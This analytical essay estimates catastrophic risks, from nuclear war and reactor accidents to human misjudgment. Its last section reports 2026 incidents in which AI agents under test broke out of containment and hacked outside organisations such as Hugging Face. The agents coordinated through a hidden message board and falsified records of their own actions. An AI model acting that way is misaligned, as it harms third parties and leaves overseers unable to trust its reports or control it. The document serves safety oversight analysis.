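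Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, was willing to put numbers in. In a 2008 article on the risks of nuclear deterrence he considered just one route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962:

| Step | Hellman's figure |
|---|---|
| A confrontation begins that could turn into such a crisis | 3 times in 50 years, or 6% a year |
| It does turn into one | 1 in 3 |
| Somebody then uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% |
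| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% |

Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 200. The total risk from all routes must be higher, and Hellman has elsewhere suggested about 1 per cent. His first two figures come from only three historical events, one of which became a full crisis. The last two are judgments, and they account for the whole 25-fold range.

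More data on the early steps helps less than one might hope. Anthony Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated in 2013 how often a false alarm might lead the United States or Russia to launch by mistake. According to a Senate report, about 150 American false alarms in the eighteen months to June 1980 led officers to confer about a possible threat, and only four went to the next level. Yet the estimate of the yearly risk still ranged from about 0.02 to 7 per cent, because nobody can tell from these records what a president would have done with an alarm that never reached him.

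These ranges are a poor basis for choosing policies. To settle an always/never question, such as whether to keep missiles ready for quick launch, a government has to compare two probabilities that could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### What 81 quiet years allow

Another approach uses only the fact that 81 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the chance of one is p in every year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)⁸¹, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent. Statisticians also use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 per cent bound on an event's probability at about 3/n after n trials without it. Here that is 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year.

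The bound excludes only very high risks. A yearly risk of 1 per cent would still leave a 44 per cent chance of the same peaceful record, which is also compatible with no risk at all. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take nearly 220 more years of peace.

The estimate also depends on whether the count starts before or after the American attacks on Japan in 1945, which were a nuclear war under Baum and colleagues' definition. Including them gives one war in about 81 years and raises the upper bound to nearly 6 per cent. Leaving them out seems more sensible for predicting a war between nuclear powers, since Japan could not retaliate.

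The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. If the risk varied from year to year, the record limits the total risk over the whole period but hardly limits the risk in any single year. Suppose the chance of war in 1962 was one in two, the top of Kennedy's range. The other 80 years could still have averaged a risk of nearly 3 per cent each, and the chance of avoiding war throughout would have been at least one in twenty. The past average also does not predict next year's risk, because the leaders and their disputes will be different.

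We can at least check the two methods against each other. One of the 60 incidents is the Second World War, and none of the other 59 led to nuclear war. That would be surprising if their average chance of doing so had been more than about 5 per cent. This rules out the most alarming interpretation of the near misses, but the record is consistent with any lower average, whether 4 per cent or one in a million.

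All these figures concern any nuclear war, or any full-scale one, and most such wars would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next century, far below the chance of war that Hellman's figures imply.

### Whether the risk has fallen

There is a reasonable case that an accidental or impulsive nuclear war is less likely than it used to be. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies twelve well-documented situations in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. Its definition is broad enough to include leaders who asked for a study of the option or raised the alert level during a crisis, yet all twelve situations began between 1948 and 1973. The last of the best-known false alarms was in 1995. Governments have also removed some of the conditions for an accident. The United States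 ended its routine flights with nuclear bombs in 1968 and took its bombers off alert in 1991, and the world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000.

But recent incidents may still be secret. American documents often stay classified for 25 years or more, so the lists would show few incidents since about 2000 even if there had been many. Even after documents are declassified, somebody has to find the incident among millions of pages and recognise it. Sagan, who searched the American records, suspected that he had found only a small part of what was there.

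Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of known cases after 2000 but a weaker one for the quarter-century before, at least in the United States, where historians have had time to look. Some of the decline is therefore probably real, but it may not last. In February 2022, days after invading Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat duty", which would count as a thirteenth case by Bennett's definition.

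### Putting "secure enough" into numbers

Some regulators decide how much risk to accept even when they are uncertain how large the risk is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor design to have a calculated chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year of operation (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, *Affirmative safety*, 2024). It also aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 per cent to certain other risks of death that Americans already face. For example, if ordinary accidents kill about one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor may add at most one death a year for every two million people living nearby.

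The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at this target rate about two should have suffered core damage. The major accidents damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami cut off the cooling. Smaller accidents, such as the one at the Fermi reactor, would add a few more.

Whether this record counts against the target depends on whether Fukushima is treated as one failure or three. If the true rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of five or more independent failures would be only about 5 per cent, while the chance of three or more would be about a third. The same wave hit all three Fukushima reactors, and calculations made for one reactor at a time miss that kind of common-cause failure. The comparison is also a little unfair to the Commission, because it includes Chernobyl,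 whose reactor the Commission never approved. American reactors alone have had one major core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is twice the target rate but could easily be bad luck.

No single plant could run long enough to show that it meets the target. By the rule of three, that would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The calculation may be wrong, but the industry is large enough for operating experience to reveal a big error eventually. A core can also melt without causing mass death, as happened at Three Mile Island.

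No comparable official target exists for nuclear war. Wasil and colleagues describe a scale for electronic safety systems on which a failure is "frequent" if its yearly chance is above one in 1,000 and "incredible" if it is below one in ten million. Full-scale nuclear war would be "frequent" on this scale at Hellman's upper figure of one in 200 a year.

Wasil and colleagues propose numerical risk limits for advanced AI, with the burden of proof on developers rather than regulators. As an illustration, they suggest that the chance of AI systems escaping human control should be below one in 100,000. To be enforceable, such a limit must specify whether it applies to each company or the whole industry, and over what period. If ten companies may each run that risk every year, the total risk over a century is about 1 per cent. Applying the same yearly limit to the whole industry would be ten times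 stricter. Checking compliance is harder still, because showing from experience alone that one company's yearly risk is that low would take 300,000 years without a failure. AI developers also lack the long records of pumps and valves that engineers use to calculate a reactor's safety.

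## Experiments and surveys on the people who decide

Psychologists can measure how often human judgment fails, much as engineers test a pump, by asking many people many questions and comparing the answers with the truth. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, far more than any earlier public study.

The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and took the survey between 2015 and 2023 at four colleges in Canada, Italy, Norway and the United States. Armed forces normally send officers to such colleges when they reach the rank of colonel. About a quarter of the participants were civilians, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts. In most classes more than 90 per cent of the students took part, so the results do not come only from those who were eager to do so.

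Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. A single answer shows little, because unlikely things sometimes happen, so Friedman grouped the answers by the probability officials gave. If people are well calibrated, 90 per cent of the statements they call 90 per cent likely are true.

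When the officials said they were 90 per cent sure that a statement was true, they were right 57 per cent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose an official assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of 100 statements, and 57 of them are true. The squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01 for each true statement and 0.9² = 0.81 for each false one, so his score is about 0.35. If he had said 57 per cent every time, his score would have been about 0.25, even though he knew no more about the subject.

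Somebody who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25. The average official did worse, at 0.28, as did 68 per cent of officials. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they claimed so much certainty that their scores lost the benefit of that knowledge.

All nineteen classes were overconfident. Friedman found no significant difference between soldiers and civilians or between men and women. Americans were slightly more overconfident than the others, perhaps because the survey was in English. He could not compare individual countries because he did not ask for nationality, which would have identified people in small classes. Most of the officers were at a similar stage of their careers, so the study provides little evidence on whether generals judge better than majors.

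A bias this widespread is a shared cause of failure, because advisers who are all too sure will mislead a leader in the same direction. If some were too sure and others too timid, their mistakes might cancel out. Friedman notes that the research on groups is mixed. Discussion can reduce bias when members hold different views and make it worse when they already agree.

He also found that people lean towards whichever claim they are asked about. He asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110. If warning officers lean the same way, an officer whose superior asks "Is this an attack?" will start out too ready to say yes, which makes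 a false alarm more likely.

### What two minutes of training did

At the start of the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a text that took about two minutes to read. It explained that earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better by claiming less certainty. These officials scored 0.274 on average, while 643 who had not seen the text scored 0.291.

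The text therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and the score for answering "50 per cent" throughout. That is a large improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. This fits the view that institutions can make outcomes more secure without making them safe. It is only one small example, though, and nobody tested the officials again later, so the improvement may have faded within days.

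Other results suggest that organisations can improve calibration further. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that recruited members of the public, events that participants called 95 per cent likely happened about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Friedman's officials. Friedman also cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found them underconfident. The analysts made those forecasts as part of their jobs, whereas the officials were giving quick answers to a survey. An organisation's finished work can therefore be better calibrated than its members' first impressions, although a warning officer with eight minutes may have time only for a first impression.

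### Trained crews in a simulated accident

Nuclear power plant operators practise for emergencies in full-size copies of their control rooms, where researchers can safely watch them fail. In the International HRA Empirical Study (HRA stands for human reliability analysis), fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents at Halden in Norway. In one accident, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the leaking generator and isolate it.

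| What the crews faced | Crews that missed the time limit |
|---|---|
| A burst tube with the usual warning signs | 1 of 14 |
| A burst tube, with a second fault hiding the usual signs | 7 of 14 |
| A leaking relief valve that the panel showed as open | 0 of 7 |
| A leaking relief valve that the panel showed as closed | 7 of 7 |

The misleading valve signal resembles the one at Three Mile Island, although these crews worked decades later in an industry that had studied that accident closely. They had only five minutes to block the leak and might have found it with more time. But the failure rate among similarly trained people ranged from zero to 100%, depending on what the panel showed. Better indicators may therefore reduce errors more than better operators would.

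Fourteen crews are too few to measure the rate of rare errors, for which analysts have long relied on a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It gives error rates of roughly one to three in a thousand for simple steps such as reading a meter or following a short checklist. Many of its figures rest on expert judgment, so risk calculations that use them may be less reliable than they appear.

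### Whether a second checker helps

The handbook also assumes that someone checking another person's routine work with written instructions misses about one error in ten. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested double-checking among hospital nurses in a randomised trial. Forty-three pairs of nurses prepared drugs for a simulated critically ill patient, and the researchers had planted two errors. In some pairs one nurse did the checking, and in the others both did.

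Of the nurses who checked alone, 54 per cent noticed that a vial held the wrong drug, and every pair who checked together did. For the other error, a dose that did not suit the patient's weight, the detection rates were 9 per cent for single nurses and 33 per cent for pairs.

The second nurse clearly helped with the vial and probably helped with the dose, though the trial was too small to be sure about the dose. If two nurses each had an independent 9 per cent chance of spotting the wrong dose, at least one would spot it about 17 per cent of the time. The pairs did better than that, so there was no sign of the shirking that Sagan feared, but two-thirds of them still missed the error. In some cases the first nurse noticed a mistake and the second talked her out of acting on it.

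Using the handbook's figure of one in ten for this task would have understated the chance of a miss almost sevenfold. A nurse's dose calculation differs from a reactor operator's checklist, so the figure for one should not be applied to the other. The trial does show that a checker's value depends on the kind of error, since the same people caught all the errors of one kind and a third of the other.

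A second person helps less when both people rely on the same machine. In a simulated flight task, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues (2000) found that crews of two were as likely as single operators to miss a problem that their automated aid had failed to flag, and as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

### Members of the public choose a nuclear strike

Researchers can't run trials on actual decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they ask people to imagine making one. Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults online. Participants read a news story about a ground war against Iran that the United States was sure to win. They could let the war continue and lose American soldiers, or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The researchers varied the expected troop losses from 100 to 40,000, and for some participants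 left them out. The strike would kill either 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

When the story gave no figure for troop losses, about one person in seven preferred the strike. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, support rose to 50 per cent for the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 36 per cent for the one that would kill 2 million. Even to save 100 soldiers, more than 20 per cent chose a nuclear strike.

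Slovic and colleagues attribute these answers to cognitive biases, but rising support is not a bias in itself, because a person willing to trade lives for lives should become more willing as more soldiers are at risk. The indifference to Iranian deaths is harder to defend. Until expected troop losses reached 8,000, the two strikes had about the same support, although one would kill twenty times as many people.

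Later in the survey, every participant could choose between the ground war and either of the two strikes:

| Strike that participants saw first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either strike when offered both |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Kills 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

The jump in the bottom row could come from people who thought all along that 2 million deaths were too many and 100,000 acceptable, but who could say so only once the smaller strike was available. The last column is more troubling, because by then both groups had the same options and differed only in which strike they had been randomly assigned to see first. Support for going nuclear still differed by nearly eight percentage points, which is unlikely to be an accident with almost 1,500 people in each group. Participants who began with the larger strike apparently came to see the smaller one as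 a bargain, a word that one of them used.

The order in which officers present options to a president might therefore affect what he does. Slovic and colleagues recommend that nuclear menus always include a real non-nuclear option, that procedures guarantee time and dissent, and that no single person hold the authority to launch. They tested none of these remedies, and the first would not have been enough in their own experiment, because the ground war was always an option.

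The survey also asked about eight attitudes that the researchers consider punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more of them were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held one or none. Most of the difference between Republicans and Democrats disappeared among people with similar scores. Women supported a strike more often than men when the story gave a figure for American deaths, and less often when it gave none.

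The participants were members of the public who were paid a small amount, whereas a president would have advisers, secret information and responsibility for the result. Public attitudes still matter to a leader who wants to stay in office. About 70 per cent of all the choices were for continuing the ground war.

### The step from samples to leaders

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, applies this kind of research to heads of government. Her article is a review and reports no new experiment. It concentrates on four biases:

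- **Overconfidence** is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies.
- **The planning fallacy** is underestimating how long one's own plans will take and what they will cost.
- **The illusion of validity** is trusting a prediction because it makes a coherent story.
- **The prominence effect** is letting one easily justified aim, such as protecting one's own citizens, crowd out everything else.

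She illustrates the illusion of validity with a study by the psychologist Scott Plous. People judged a nuclear war that followed a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, because the second includes it, but it can seem more likely because it tells a story.

McDermott argues that these biases are most dangerous in what political scientists call personalist leaders, who rule with few institutional constraints. Such leaders often rose by trusting their instincts, so they have reason to keep doing so. They also promote loyal people over competent ones, and loyal people seldom tell a ruler that he is wrong. People become well calibrated through frequent, honest feedback, which weather forecasters get every day. A dictator may never get such feedback, so the mechanism is plausible.

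There is much less evidence about the leaders themselves than about the biases. It consists mostly of historical examples, such as Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick victory in Ukraine, and a reader who already knows how a war went can easily find overconfidence in the person who started it. Friedman's study is one of McDermott's sources, so it should not count as separate support for her conclusions. The most relevant experiment she cites is a war game in which players who overrated their own chances were more likely to attack, but those players were not running a country.

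She recommends asking why one might be wrong, appointing a devil's advocate and practising by making predictions that someone scores. She accepts that the leaders who most need these habits are the least likely to adopt them. Democracies offer partial protection, because a right to dissent helps only if the leader has to hear the dissent. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter grew tired of his secretary of state's objections to a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and held the decisive meetings while the secretary was away.

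### Language models in the leader's place

Experiments can also test whether machines would do better than leaders with these weaknesses. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

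At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of all-out nuclear attack. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Payne writes in King's College London's *Shall we play a game* that the models' responses showed little horror at nuclear war, even after reminders of its consequences.

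GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and 100 per cent of the time in games with one. The two kinds of game also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference. Anyone who had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it proved to be.

Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a rule that Payne wrote into the game to represent accidents turned it into all-out war. Under this rule, each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme by one to three steps, so a side that took ten such actions had a 40 to 80 per cent chance of at least one accident.

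*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how Payne handles this. He reports the accidents, but elsewhere describes GPT as "willing" to reach full-scale war and says in some footnotes that the model chose it. The post adds that one of the accidents jumped three steps, and that both games ended immediately, so neither side could explain or respond. Petrov and the officers at NORAD had at least a few minutes to correct a mistake.

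The criticism holds for the all-out wars, but not for the 95 per cent figure. The rule applied only to actions already at the nuclear level, so it cannot explain why the models reached that level. The scoring may explain more, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. A model simply trying to win had good reason to escalate, as a human player would.

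Payne ran no games with human players for comparison, so his results cannot show that machines are worse than people. But he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also warns that 21 games is a small sample and that newer models may behave differently. War on the Rocks considers his work more careful than the headlines about it.

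Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) goes further and argues that no political leader would surrender such a decision, or follow a machine's advice against his own judgment. It argues that faster weapons are more dangerous because they leave people less time to decide. The claim about advice is less convincing, because Skitka's crews followed a faulty aid without anyone ordering them to, and a leader with six minutes to decide may not have formed a judgment of his own.

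### When the stakes are real

No participant in these studies could start a war or cause a reactor meltdown. Real danger might make people more careful, since officials put more effort into a decision than into a survey, as Friedman acknowledges. It might also make them perform worse, through fear, exhaustion and lack of time. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. A crew in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift, so simulator studies may understate how long people take to notice a fault. They may also overstate how badly people cope after noticing it, because researchers deliberately choose difficult accidents.

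Heads of government almost never take part in such research. The closest substitutes are the officials Friedman surveyed, who were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online for the same survey. This is some reason to think that experience of government does not remove overconfidence, and so to take studies of the public seriously. It is a weaker reason to apply the survey on nuclear strikes to presidents, because a person can be overconfident about defence budgets and still be very reluctant to kill 100,000 people.

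The experiments are more trustworthy for comparing two arrangements than for estimating a failure rate. The nurses' 33 per cent is not a usable estimate for missile crews. But the nurses who worked with a second checker and the officials who read the warning about overconfidence were chosen at random, so the improvements were probably real, and there is no obvious reason why a crisis would make either measure harmful. A defence ministry can therefore decide whether to give a two-minute briefing without knowing exactly how often its officers are wrong.

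## The record of AI developers and governments in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been trying to measure how dangerous the systems were. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, the people running these tests could do real damage. Both companies have published accounts of what they did.

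The systems were AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. In a typical cybersecurity test, an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers run such tests without many of the safeguards they put on public products, because the safeguards would hide what a model can do. The test environment is then almost the only thing containing the agent. One deliberate decision has removed several layers of protection at once, which is a kind of common-cause failure.

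### A misunderstanding between two companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran some of its tests in environments that belonged to Irregular, an outside security firm. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. In six test runs, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers.

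The earliest incident dates from April, and neither company noticed the open connection until late July. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the records more carefully afterwards. These steps required no new science. As with the leaking drain at Pirbright, the weakness lay at the boundary between two organisations' responsibilities. Anthropic now says it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible response.

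The search for these incidents went much better than the tests had. Anthropic began it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. It halted all its cyber evaluations on the first day, as soon as it saw signs of trouble, and had found all three incidents by the second day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training.

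Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often containment fails. The runs were not independent, since a single misunderstanding could expose many of them, and the models change every few months. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three involved, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

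Anthropic sees this as a hint that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases are not enough to establish it. It also classifies the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That classification is fair where the model had good reason to believe the false instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. It also reflects better on Anthropic's product than an alignment failure would.

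The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. There is some other evidence of one, however. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI, published a review of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the review documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or leaving a test environment. The incidents show that the problem was not confined to one company. But as with the early counts of laboratory infections, there is no total to compare them with, so they do not show how common the problem was.

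### OpenAI's missed alarms

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to do well in a cybersecurity test.

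OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. A separate technical report by OpenAI gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
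| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents | Staff stopped the tests and connected them with the break-in |

The entry for 27 June is the most troubling. The responders had worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the service's compromise did not know about the message board. They treated the compromise as a security breach, and the repairs removed the message board only as a side effect. NORAD's similarly narrow fix after the 1979 false alarm lasted almost seven months, but OpenAI's agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

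Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings, which is correct but makes the choices look easier than they were. Cybersecurity tests are meant to produce odd behaviour, and OpenAI has not said how many alerts its staff handled in those weeks. Dismissing this one would be no safer if they had seen hundreds of harmless ones, but it would be more understandable.

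OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its employees' internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later trials, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran both checks itself. It also improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened, so the software might have done less well against an incident OpenAI had not seen before.

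The test also gave the agents a bad incentive. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because the test's designers had made mistakes. The agents had learned to keep trying, and OpenAI now wants to reward them for saying that a task is broken.

Some safeguards worked, including an important one outside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, announced it and replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had its own staff, alarms and reasons to look, so it was far more independent of OpenAI's mistakes than another team inside OpenAI would have been.

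### Stopping, and starting again

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it halted commercially important work. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes a voluntary pause impossible.

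OpenAI also changed its rule for severe alerts. A responder who cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false is now expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before the *Challenger* launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. A missile crew should instead wait for confirmation before acting, because a launch, unlike a pause, cannot be reversed. OpenAI's rule still depends on people accepting many needless pauses, and they may start calling alerts false too quickly.

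In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. An escape so soon after the first overhaul is evidence that the repairs were incomplete. But OpenAI says it contained this one, so detection may have improved.

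During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out difficult routes, and the July agents had persisted with difficult ones for days.

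On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

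OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Press reports said that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This check came earlier and was less disruptive than a pause after a break-in, because the public did not yet have the model. But as with the pauses, OpenAI's own leaders decided when to stop and when it was safe to continue, and no outsider had to agree.

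### Investigators who come by invitation

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident and published their findings on the same day as the company's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the team evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

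That finding matters for any oversight system that relies on logs. Strulovici's argument about monitors assumed that a later checker might run out of evidence, and here the subject of the investigation could sometimes alter that evidence. The investigators also had around 1,300 very long records to examine, so they added another fallible overseer by delegating much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

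The review was independent in some respects and dependent in others:

- METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.
- OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.
- OpenAI first offered two days on site, then invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete.
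- The team wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders, and admits that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

The last point is a mild form of the problem of who guards the guards. An investigator whose next case depends on an invitation has a reason to soften criticism. To its credit, the team disclosed this itself.

Readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed in the comments about how much the arrangement was worth. One compared it to an earlier inquiry at OpenAI that he considered close to a cover-up, while another pointed to the two return visits. The second reader is more convincing, because a company intent on hiding things would be unlikely to have supplied more records after investigators complained about gaps.

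The narrow scope is a stronger objection. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that it formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They asked about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue therefore has no independent explanation. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, criticises OpenAI's report for also omitting its employees' reasoning. Vaughan could explain *Challenger* only because she had records of what engineers and managers told each other, and no comparable records are public in this case.

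Before the review came out, METR had called for more than this. It wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of serious ones, with the right to interview staff, run the models and examine the training data. Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information, since training methods are trade secrets and details of a break-in could help criminals. Air-crash investigators face similar conflicts, but they have a legal right of access.

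### Drift or learning

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are structurally prone to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, and that a company can drift towards disaster while completing every safety procedure. They identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases and argue that all four are present in AI development. The events of 2026 fit some of these better than others:

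| Mechanism | What it means | The record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Rivals and deadlines make safety work look like delay, so people who want to stop must prove the danger | OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June, but their reasons are unknown; the later pauses point the other way |
| False assurance | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Anthropic ran tests for months without noticing that some were connected to the internet |
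| Structural secrecy | Divisions between teams keep warnings from people who could act | OpenAI staff saw the agents' messages in May, but the leaders responding in July did not know about the message board |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators grow close to companies and rely on their work | There was little outside oversight to erode, and companies accepted more of it after July |

Structural secrecy fits this record best. Erosion fits badly because it requires a working regulator that later weakened, as the FAA did in overseeing Boeing. AI companies have mostly checked themselves from the start. That may be worse, but it calls for building an overseer rather than restoring one.

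The analogy with *Challenger* is also loose. NASA's engineers knowingly accepted the same damage to the seals for years, whereas OpenAI's staff had a few weeks between the first messages and the break-in, and they repaired what they recognised as faults. Failing to understand a warning needs a different remedy from getting used to one. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which meant choosing cases that ended in disaster. They accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends that way.

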